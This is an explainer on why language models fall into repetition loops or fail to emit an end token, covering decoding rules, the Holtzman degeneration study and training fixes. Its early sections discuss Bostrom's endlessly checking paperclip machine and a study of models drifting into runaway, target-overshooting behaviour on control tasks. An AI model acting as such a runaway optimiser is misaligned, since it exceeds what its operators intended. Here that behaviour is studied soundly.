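# Repetition loops and failure to stop in language model generation

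## How language models generate text and how generation is meant to end

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Repetition loops and failure to stop are two faults of that process. In a repetition loop, the model produces the same span repeatedly, word for word. In a failure to stop, also called non-termination, the model never produces the special symbol that marks the end of a text, so it continues until an outside limit cuts it off. The two faults often occur together, though either can occur alone. Both appeared in the neural text generators of the 2010s and still occur in the systems of 2026.

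Repetition loops and failures to stop are worth studying because they waste computation and spoil answers. They also bear on a question from AI safety theory about whether a system that learns by copying people also learns to finish what it is doing, as people do.

### Endless checking, and a reply to it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the worry that a machine with a limited goal might never stop in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose a machine's only aim is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be entirely sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. As long as some chance of a mistake remains, checking again and fixing any errors slightly raises the probability of success, while halting does not. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary from late 2014, gives the same argument with ten paperclips.

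The argument assumes that the machine's only goal is to succeed at this task and that checking does nothing to hinder that goal. If the machine has a second goal that competes for the same resources, or a deadline after which further work no longer counts, another check will eventually do more harm than good.

Readers soon noticed that people do not behave like this. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one commenter cited Herbert Simon's view that people "satisfice", accepting an answer that is good enough and moving on to the next problem. Another replied that human minds are messy products of natural selection, and that someone who wrote a mind from scratch could give it a single thing to maximise. On that view, engineers have to build in stopping. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes this as a property to aim for, with the example of a system that is asked to paint one car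 pink, does so, and then stops.

Language models changed this debate because their developers fit them to an enormous quantity of human writing rather than building them from scratch in that sense. A newer reply to Bostrom is therefore that people end their sentences, letters and chores, and a model that copies the written record of this well will copy the endings too.

The reply to Bostrom is informal, but similar arguments have been published. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. The same reasoning applied to endless checking gives the reply to Bostrom. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also argues that imitation has safety benefits, because the goal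 is only to produce what safe humans would produce. In the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, one character points out that models learn from data to go from a spill to finding a sponge, without searching over possible plans. Models presumably also learn from data when to stop cleaning.

Some writers who expect ruthless AI do not apply that prediction to language models. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* warns about reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, and calls language models profoundly different.

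"Imitation" is an imprecise word for what models are trained to do. According to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, they are trained to predict human errors rather than to make them. This distinction matters for stopping because a predictor only supplies probabilities. A separate procedure turns them into text, and that procedure may not preserve what the model learned about endings.

### Tokens, training and the end-of-sequence token

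Language models process and generate text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these powers, so token *i* with score *z*ᵢ gets probability e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ). These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The system picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

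*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this cycle as continuing "until a stop token or maximum length". The stop token, or EOS (end-of-sequence) token, is part of the model's vocabulary, and the model gives it a probability at every step, like any other token. The maximum length is a token budget that the operator sets. It guarantees that generation ends, but it can cut the text off before the answer is complete or the model has given any sign of finishing.

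The probabilities come from maximum-likelihood training. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to maximize the logarithm of this product, summed over the training texts. No term in the sum measures whether a task was completed. The model learns to end text only because developers place an EOS token after each document, and it learns to predict that token in the same way as any other. A document of a thousand tokens provides only one example of stopping, after a thousand examples of continuing.

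A base model, which has had only this training, therefore learns where documents end. These may not be the places where a task ends, since a web page may stop in the middle of an argument or continue for pages after the useful part. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on chosen examples or rewards, producing a fine-tuned model. The example answers end with an EOS token or an end-of-turn token that serves the same purpose, so the model learns to mark the end of a reply with that token.

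The imitation argument is correct in one idealised case. Suppose that at every point in every text, the model's distribution matched how often human writers continue with each token, including how often they stop. A system that sampled tokens in exactly those proportions would produce each text as often as human writers do. Its texts would therefore have the same distribution of lengths as human texts, and it would stop as reliably as people do.

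Real systems fall short of this case in two ways. First, the model's distribution is an estimate, and small errors in it can grow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) warn in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake by an imitator can lead to completely different events. Second, most systems do not sample tokens with the probabilities the model assigns them.

### Decoding rules

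The decoding rule is the procedure that turns next-token distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it is fast and gives the same output every time, but lists repetitive, generic text among its faults. Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable text overall. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it maximises only the probability of the next token, and a very likely first word may be followed only by unlikely second words.

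Beam search tries to fix this by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them, adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities in each, and keeps the few with the highest totals. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes this process as running until a maximum length or until an EOS token appears. Every added token lowers the total, so the raw score favours short texts. An immediate EOS with a probability of only 5 per cent scores −3.0 in natural logarithms, which is higher than any continuation of five or more tokens at 50 per cent each. Practitioners usually divide the score by some power of the length to offset this. Beam search remains useful in translation, where there is a correct output to find, but by 2026 conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

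Pure sampling draws each token at random from the model's unaltered distribution, as the idealised case requires. That distribution has a long tail of tens of thousands of tokens whose tiny probabilities the model has estimated badly, and together they come up often enough to derail a text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that maximising probability gave bland text or loops, and that the raw distribution had an unreliable tail that needed cutting.

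Before drawing a token, the system divides every score by a number *T*, the temperature. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. As *T* grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely, as *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, explains. At any temperature in between, every token keeps some probability.

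Truncation excludes the less probable tokens from sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread over many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few. Both methods give every token outside the set a probability of exactly zero, including the EOS token if it falls outside.

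### What the rules do to a five per cent chance of stopping

Suppose that at some point in a text the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and gives EOS the remaining 0.05. This amounts to an estimate that five in a hundred human texts that reached this point would end here. The probability that generation stops here depends on the decoding rule.

| Decoding rule | First word | Second word | Third word | EOS |
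|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Temperature 2 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 to three words and 0.05 to the end-of-sequence token (EOS), greedy decoding picks the first word. Top-k sampling with *k* = 2 keeps the first two words and drops the third along with EOS. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps all three words, because the first two add up to only 0.8 and the third brings the total to 0.95, but it excludes EOS. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and then divides each by their sum, 0.365. This lowers the probability of EOS from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

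The differences compound over many steps. If the same four probabilities applied at every step, pure sampling would produce texts averaging 20 tokens, counting the EOS, and fewer than one text in a hundred would run past 100 tokens. At temperature 0.5, the average would be 146 tokens, and about half the texts would run past 100. Under greedy decoding, or either form of truncation at these settings, no text would end.

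The model's probability distribution changes with every token. At the obvious end of a document, the model may give EOS nearly all of the probability, and then every decoding rule will nearly always pick it. The risk arises where a text could end but need not. Human writers sometimes stop at these points, and the model correctly gives EOS a modest probability, but the decoding rule discards it. From 2020 onwards, researchers proved results about when generation must end.

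Looser settings, such as *k* = 4 or *p* = 0.96, would have kept EOS in the example, but they also let more unsuitable tokens back in from the tail of the distribution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the choice as a balance, since values that are too small push the output towards greedy decoding and values that are too large risk degenerate text. Both rules select tokens by probability alone, so they can't separate an unlikely but sensible ending from equally unlikely nonsense.

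### How an ending can go wrong

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France. In a word-for-word loop, the model outputs "The capital is Paris" again and again, which simple software can catch by matching strings. A loop that changes its wording is harder to catch because no sentence recurs. For example, the model might answer Paris, restate the answer in other words, bring up Lyon as a possibility, dismiss it and return to Paris, all without making progress.

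A model that runs on produces new text. After answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, it might write a question about the capital of Germany, then the answer, then a question about Spain. For a base model, this may be excellent imitation, since web pages with one quiz question tend to have others. The output is wrong only because the user wanted one answer and the imagined page continues past it. Learning to imitate people therefore may not teach a model when to stop, because people write many documents that continue past what a given reader wants.

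Any of these can lead to non-termination, but they don't always. A loop can break after a few rounds, and a model can finish an invented quiz and then produce EOS. The opposite failure is stopping too early, as when a model produces EOS right after "The capital of France is". Raising the probability of EOS everywhere would make early stops more likely, so it can't serve as a simple fix for overlong output.

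A system that repeats itself until someone cuts it off doesn't necessarily have a goal, though it can look like Bostrom's machine. A lookup table in which "the" leads to "cat", "cat" leads to "and", and "and" leads back to "the" has no goal, yet it loops forever under greedy decoding. Bostrom's machine keeps checking because each check makes success more likely, and if someone blocked one way of checking, it would look for another. If someone removed an entry from the table, the loop would halt when it reached the missing entry.

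With real models the two can be hard to separate. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested the assumption that language models are safer than reward-driven agents because they merely predict the next token. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple control tasks such as keeping a level near a target despite random disturbances. Each run lasted 100 steps, and at every step the model saw the full record of its past actions and their rewards. In many runs the models did well for tens of steps, then drifted into oscillations that the task did not call for or drove one quantity far past its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble the behaviour of runaway optimisers, but that the runaway cases may be a form of what they call self-imitation drift, in which a model repeats its own earlier actions regardless of the results.

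The run records fit both explanations, because a model would produce much the same series whether it was copying its own slowly rising numbers or acting to increase them. A better test would change the rewards partway through a run and check whether the behaviour changes with them or continues the earlier pattern.

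## 2015–2019: the most probable text turns out to be repetitive

### Early loops

Small networks that could barely write English already fell into loops. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained a network of about 3.5 million parameters to write one character at a time, using roughly a million characters of essays by Paul Graham, who writes about startups. At a temperature of 1, it produced garbled but varied sentences about founders and investors. When Karpathy lowered the temperature almost to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, it repeated "they were all the same thing that was a startup" over and over.

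Systems built for practical tasks also repeated themselves, though less severely. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained networks to summarise news stories, using about 287,000 articles paired with reference summaries. Their basic network sometimes produced what they called "repetitive nonsense". A version that could copy words from the article got far more facts right but still repeated itself often. In its summary of a story about Nigeria's new president, two sentences in a row ended with "in the northeast part of nigeria".

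Before writing each word, these networks spread a set of weights, called attention, over the words of the article. See and colleagues suspected that the repetition came from attending to the same places again. They kept a running total of the attention each article word had received, fed the total back into the network, and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = Σᵢ min(*a*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

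Here *a*ᵢ is the attention on article word *i* at the current step and *c*ᵢ is its running total. The penalty is high when the network attends again to words it has already covered. After 3,000 more training steps, about 1 per cent of the total, the summaries contained roughly as many duplicated phrases as the reference summaries. Giving the network the running total without the penalty made no visible difference; training it to match the reference summaries did not teach it to use that information.

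These summarisers did stop. See and colleagues capped summaries at 120 tokens, and their beam search almost never reached the cap.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) blocked repetition directly. They noticed that reference summaries almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so their decoder gave a probability of zero to any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. When they trained the network with a reward for the number of word pairs its summary shared with the reference, its summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many ended abruptly. Training on a reward, like training by imitation, can therefore produce a system that runs on.

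Stories leave a model much more freedom than summaries, which are short and limited by the source article. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a network on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum. Beam search tended to return short, generic text full of common phrases from the training data. Fully random sampling sometimes chose a very unlikely word, which harmed the text that followed because the network had not been trained on such mistakes. As a compromise, they used top-k sampling with *k* = 10, which draws each word from the 10 most probable candidates. They generated 150 words for every story to make human evaluation easier, so the experiment did not test whether the network would end a story by itself.

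### Counting the loops

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues posted in 2019 and published at the ICLR conference in 2020, measured the problem. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They prompted it with the first 40 or fewer tokens of web documents held out of the training data. They generated 5,000 passages with each decoding rule, stopping each passage when the model produced its end-of-document token or the passage reached 200 tokens.

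Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, so predictable text has low perplexity.

| Source of text | Passages ending in repetition | Number out of 5,000 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
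| Human writers | 0.28% | 14 | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 3,683 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1,447 | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 443 | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 39 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 33 | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 14 | 13.82 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 18 | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 11 | 22.73 |

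Greedy decoding left nearly three-quarters of the passages in a loop. Adding some randomness was not enough to prevent loops. Top-k sampling at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, produced them more than thirty times as often as human writers did. The counts for pure sampling, human text and nucleus sampling were low (11, 14 and 18) and too close together to rank.

The measure misses loops that broke before the end of the passage, loops that began too late to complete three cycles within 200 tokens, and loops that changed their wording. It also makes beam search look better than it is. Wider beams scored better on repetition largely because they produced shorter passages, which had less room to repeat. As the beam widened, the number of distinct three-word sequences stayed constant and far below the human level.

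Holtzman and colleagues also saw self-reinforcement: each repetition of a phrase such as "I don't know" raised the probability of another.

### Why pure sampling escaped loops and still failed

Text stays in a loop only if the system picks the repeating token at every step. Suppose that GPT-2 has begun to repeat a ten-token phrase and gives each next token of the phrase a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding always repeats the phrase. Pure sampling completes one more round with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and two more rounds with probability of about 12 per cent, so it eventually draws a different token and leaves the loop.

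The same randomness made the text incoherent. Given a prompt about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, pure sampling described the unicorns as cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge." Beam search with a width of 32 continued the same prompt by repeating the name of a Mexican university.

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the incoherence of randomly sampled text on the distribution's long tail of improbable tokens. If these tokens together hold 2 per cent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage will contain four of them on average, and fewer than 2 passages in 100 will contain none. Each odd word then becomes part of the text the model has to continue, which makes a sensible next word harder to predict.

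The perplexity figures support this account. If GPT-2's distribution had matched that of human writers, its samples would have been as predictable to it as human text was. The samples had a perplexity of 22.73 and the human text 12.38, so the model was spreading its probability too widely. Pure sampling would produce human-like text, endings included, if the model imitated human writers perfectly. It failed here because GPT-2 imitated them imperfectly. The samples' low repetition rate is weak evidence of human-like writing, since text this disordered seldom stays coherent long enough to loop.

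### Nucleus sampling

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposed nucleus sampling, which samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*. The size of this set changes with the context, usually between one token and a thousand. Top-*k* sampling always keeps *k* tokens, so a small *k* makes the text bland where hundreds of next words are reasonable, and a large *k* lets in nonsense where only one or two are. At *p* = 0.95, nucleus sampling produced text with a perplexity closer to that of human text than any other decoding rule tested did, but loops return when *p* is too low.

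Nucleus sampling also scored highest in a test where a classifier tried to tell human passages from generated ones, using the model's probabilities and annotators' ratings of how typical each passage seemed. A score of 1 means that the classifier could do no better than guess. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k sampling with *k* = 640 scored 0.94, and pure sampling scored 0.67.

Those scores need some caution, because the test used softened versions of both truncation rules and the gap between their scores was small. In a first attempt, both rules scored almost zero because they give most tokens a probability of exactly zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed a little of the untruncated distribution back in before generating the text for this test.

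*Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020) also favored nucleus sampling, though this part of the study is based on its authors' own reading of generated stories. They found that the nucleus stories were vivid but tended to wander off topic, and that top-k stories with *k* = 40 varied from almost human to unintelligible.

### Human text is not the most probable text

The perplexities suggest that a more thorough search than beam search would not have found better sentences. GPT-2 gave a typical token of human text a probability of about 8 per cent, and a typical token of beam-search text about 68 per cent. Beam search was already producing text far more probable under the model than human writing, and a more thorough search would have looked for text that was more probable still.

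People rarely write many highly predictable words in a row before using a less likely word that carries more information. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is an intrinsic property of human language, and cited the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that people avoid stating the obvious. They argued that a model that assigns probabilities one word at a time, without accounting for the whole text, will have trouble capturing this property. They therefore predicted that larger models or better architectures would probably not solve the problem if trained on the same objective.

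The observation about GPT-2 is well supported, but the prediction doesn't follow from it alone. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, although its chance is less than one in 10²². Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this coin would print heads forever, so maximising probability can fail even when the model has no errors, and explaining the failure doesn't require Grice.

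Unlike a coin toss, each word in a text depends on the words before it. If people who have written a sentence three times usually move on, a model that has learned this will give a fourth repetition a low probability, and greedy decoding will leave the loop. Larger models could therefore loop less if they learn better what people do after repeating themselves.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) remarked in passing in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that these traps affect modern models less under greedy decoding. Later sections describe the experiments that tested the prediction.

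### The most probable output is often nothing

With a wide enough beam, beam search stopped too early instead of looping. On the unicorn prompt, it looped with a width of 32, but with a width of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL both stopped immediately after the prompt.

The bias of raw scores towards short texts can explain this. A 200-token passage with a perplexity of 1.48 has a total probability of about one in 10³⁴, so an empty text is more probable even if the model gives an immediate EOS a probability of one in a billion. A narrow beam may miss the empty text because it keeps only a few of the most probable first tokens and drops EOS if it ranks below them. A wider beam can keep EOS while the scores of the longer candidates fall. A loop may be the most probable text of a given length, but a much shorter text can easily be more probable.

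Translation systems behaved similarly. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows that the quality of English–German translations peaked at a beam width of 10 and fell at larger widths as the outputs became too short.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search procedure that is certain to find the most probable translation. It starts with the score of the translation that beam search found. It then explores other translations word by word and abandons each one as soon as its score falls below that of the best complete translation so far. This can't miss the most probable translation, because extending a translation can only lower its score.

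Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8 per cent of them, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an EOS token. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 29.3 for greedy decoding and 30.3 for beam search with a width of 10. The beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences, and these misses kept it from returning empty translations. They concluded that such systems need "just the right amount" of search error.

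The problem was worst for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all of those above 40 tokens. Suppose that each token of a good 40-token translation has a probability of 80 per cent. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in 7,500, so an immediate EOS with a probability of one in 5,000 is more probable. The empty translation also has only one form, so its probability isn't divided among many possible wordings, as it is for good translations.

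Ruling out very short outputs helped little. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only about 30 to 50 per cent as long as the source. Dividing each translation's score by its length brought the lengths back to normal, but exact search still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search. A stronger translation model reduced the share of sentences whose most probable translation was empty to 25.8 per cent, which suggests that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it.

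Stahlberg and Byrne called this a failure of the model, and they are right that a human translator would not return an empty translation. But a model's probabilities can be very close to human behaviour even when its most probable output is one that no person would produce. In the 40-token example, pure sampling would return an empty translation once in 5,000 attempts, while a system that found the most probable translation would return one every time.

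### Why cutting off the tail works

Truncation was in wide use before anyone had a precise account of why it worked. Finlayson and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, offered one. Let *p*ᵢ be the true probability that a human text continues with token *i*, and let *q*ᵢ be the model's estimate. Assume that the model never underestimates a token by more than a fixed factor, so that for some number δ and every token,

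*q*ᵢ ≥ e^(−δ) × *p*ᵢ

The model's probabilities must add up to 1. If every other token has at least a certain share, only so much is left over for token *i*:

*q*ᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *q*ⱼ ≤ 1 − e^(−δ) × (1 − *p*ᵢ)

A token that no person would write at this point has *p*ᵢ = 0, so the model can give it a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ). If the decoding rule discards every token at or below that probability, every remaining token is one a person might have written. Top-k and nucleus sampling both discard tokens below a probability threshold that they recompute at each step.

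The guarantee depends on a very accurate model. The safe cut-off is 0.05 if the model never gives a token less than 95 per cent of its true probability, but 0.5 if it sometimes gives a token only half its true probability. Finlayson and colleagues tested one setting with a cut-off of at most 0.002, which would be safe only if the model never gave any token less than 99.8 per cent of its true probability. The theorem explains why cutting off the tail should help, but real models are unlikely to be accurate enough for it to guarantee that the settings people use are safe.

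The guarantee also only excludes tokens that people would never write. The cut-off can still remove tokens that they would write, including an EOS token whose modest probability the model has estimated correctly.

When the model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no single cut-off can remove the bad token and keep the good one. Finlayson and colleagues traced some of these errors to the last step of the computation. The GPT-2 versions they tested compute the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary from a list of only about 700 to 1,200 numbers, so there are many distributions they can't express, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

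Its effects are partly predictable, and Finlayson and colleagues used this to design a different test. The test rejects a token if some distribution that gives it zero probability could have led a well-trained model to the same output. In a worked example with three tokens, the test rejects a token with a probability of 33 per cent and keeps one with 17 per cent.

No rule was best at every GPT-2 model size, but the new test did better than a plain cut-off when the settings were strict and the output was close to greedy. Human judges slightly preferred its text, by 43 per cent to 38 at one setting and 48 to 47 at another, with the remaining comparisons tied.

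## 2019–2023: proposed causes of repetition and the training fixes they led to

Nucleus sampling kept GPT-2 out of most loops without changing the model's probabilities, but greedy decoding from the same model still looped. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups looked for the fault in training instead, and each designed a fix based on its explanation. A successful fix is only partial evidence for the explanation, because penalising repetition during training is likely to reduce it whatever the cause.

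### The training objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed repetition on maximum-likelihood training. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikitext-103, which contains over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They gave it 50 words of an article it had not seen and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding. On average, 43 per cent of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 per cent in human text.

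"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" (2019) attributed repetition to two flaws in the standard training objective. The objective rewards the model for giving the correct next word a high probability, but puts little weight on whether that word ranks first, which is all that matters under greedy decoding. It also scores one word at a time on human text, so it does not address the errors that build up when the model continues its own output.

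Welleck and colleagues also reported that the model favoured repeats even when continuing human text. Its top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, whereas the actual next word was one of those words only 49 per cent of the time. This gap doesn't show that the model's probabilities are wrong, because even a perfect model's top prediction is always the most likely word, while people often choose a less likely one.

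Their fix, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each step, the loss becomes

loss = −log P(correct word) − α × Σ log(1 − P(*c*))

where the sum runs over every earlier word *c* in the text except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms and α = 1, an earlier word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.11.

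This token-level version uses only human text. In a sequence-level version, the model generates a continuation, and the penalty applies to each generated word that is part of a repeated sequence. Welleck and colleagues used this version for 1,500 further updates, alternating at random with the original training loss. They measured the share of four-word sequences that duplicated an earlier one in the same continuation.

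| Training | Duplicates, greedy decoding | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The sequence-level version also cut duplicates in GPT-2's output from 50.6 to 4.2 per cent. In pairwise comparisons where both models used beam search, paid raters preferred text from the model with both kinds of unlikelihood training to the original model's text 82 per cent of the time. When the original model used nucleus sampling instead, they preferred the unlikelihood-trained model's text 59 per cent of the time, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus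 sampling 83 per cent of the time.

These results show that changing the training objective can reduce repetition, but a model that minimizes the new objective no longer imitates human text exactly. Suppose that only two words are possible at some point, one already used and one new, and that people choose each half the time. With α = 1, the token-level loss is lowest when the model gives the used word a probability of one third, so a model trained this way would avoid repetition more than people do.

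Every continuation in the main experiments was 100 words long, so the experiments measured repetition but not whether the model would have ended the text.

### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attributed repetition to human language itself. They used a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current word. A matrix *B* lists the probability that each word follows each other word, with the end-of-sequence token (EOS) kept separate. The matrix power *B*ᵏ gives the probability of getting from one word to another in *k* steps, so its diagonal gives the probability of returning to the starting word after *k* steps.

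A repetition needs the same return trip twice in a row. Fu and colleagues therefore used *B*²ᵏ and defined the average repetition probability as

*R* = Σₖ tr(*B*²ᵏ) / *m*ᵏ

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and *m* is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Under greedy decoding each word has exactly one successor, so *m* = 1 and *R* can be infinite. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a greedy Markov model must reuse a word within 10,001 steps. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever, unless it reaches EOS first.

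Fu and colleagues then derived upper limits on *R*. One limit rises with a word's inflow, which is the sum of the probabilities of moving to it from every other word. If 500 words each lead to "of" with a probability of 0.4, those words alone give "of" an inflow of 200. "States" may also be common, but if it nearly always follows "United", its inflow is close to 1. They concluded that high-inflow words cause repetition because text returns to them easily, and that high frequency alone does not cause it.

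The limits on *R* fall as the probability of EOS rises. When Fu and colleagues raised the score of EOS in a model trained on Wikitext-103, the share of repeated word sequences under greedy decoding fell from 73 to 66 per cent. The analysis also implies that truncation by itself doesn't reduce repetition, since it concentrates probability on fewer words.

Fu and colleagues' fix, rebalanced encoding, merges pairs in which one word very often leads to the next, so that "involved in" becomes a single vocabulary item. They compared it with other methods after adjusting the temperature so that each produced text about as predictable as human writing. Rebalanced encoding left 15.6 per cent of sequences repeated, compared with 19.1 per cent for nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95. Human raters gave it almost the same score for repetition as nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9 (3.40 against 3.38). The example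 chosen to illustrate the method contains four sentences saying that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom, with little changed except the month.

The main weakness is the Markov assumption. Fu and colleagues extended their result to real models by treating the effect of earlier words as small random changes to *B* that average out to zero. But in a loop, earlier words consistently shift the probabilities in one direction. A Markov model gives a phrase the same chance of another repetition after one copy as after a hundred, whereas Holtzman and colleagues had already seen that chance rise in GPT-2 as the phrase repeated.

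A later test also counts against the inflow account. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave language models random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context. These conditions are close to a Markov model, so they should favour the inflow account. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for the comparison, the token where the process most often ended up had high inflow. But when Vera Zúñiga compared that token with the 50 closest to it in frequency, its inflow was unusually high in only one model. The process ended at common words, and inflow explained nothing beyond their frequency.

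### How each copy makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured self-reinforcement. A model can assign "oranges" a different probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every word in every copy.

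After a single copy, more than 90 per cent of the words had a higher probability than they had the first time, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were initially more probable. This helps explain why greedy decoding, which writes probable sentences, is so prone to loops.

The model can't have learned that any particular random string tends to recur, so it must have learned something more general, such as predicting whatever followed the same words last time. Researchers later traced this to parts of the network called copying circuits.

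Human writing contains few examples that could teach a model to stop repeating itself. In Wikitext-103, only 0.02 per cent of sentences immediately repeat the one before. A model trained on this text therefore almost never sees someone write the same sentence three times and then move on.

DITTO, the fix that Xu and colleagues proposed, supplies artificial examples. It takes a sentence from the training text and repeats it until it fills the model's input. The loss for each word in each copy is

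loss = −log(1 − |P(word in this copy) − λ × P(word in previous copy)|)

The loss is zero when a word's probability is λ times what it was in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a word with a probability of 0.8 in one copy has a target of 0.4 in the next and, if it reaches that, 0.2 in the one after. Half of the updates used these artificial texts, and the other half were ordinary training updates.

Xu and colleagues tested DITTO on Wikitext-103 with the same kind of network that Welleck and colleagues used. Under greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 44.2 to 22.0 per cent and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5 to 2.85 per cent. Perplexity on human text fell from 25.68 to 24.33, so the model also became slightly better at predicting that text.

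The full version of unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, leaving 7.6 per cent of four-word sequences duplicated, but the text it produced usually had little to do with the prompt. That text scored 0.48 on MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.77 for DITTO and 0.34 for ordinary training. Unlikelihood training also left self-reinforcement in place, with each extra copy still raising the probability of another, whereas after DITTO the probability fell quickly with each copy.

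### Repetition in the training data

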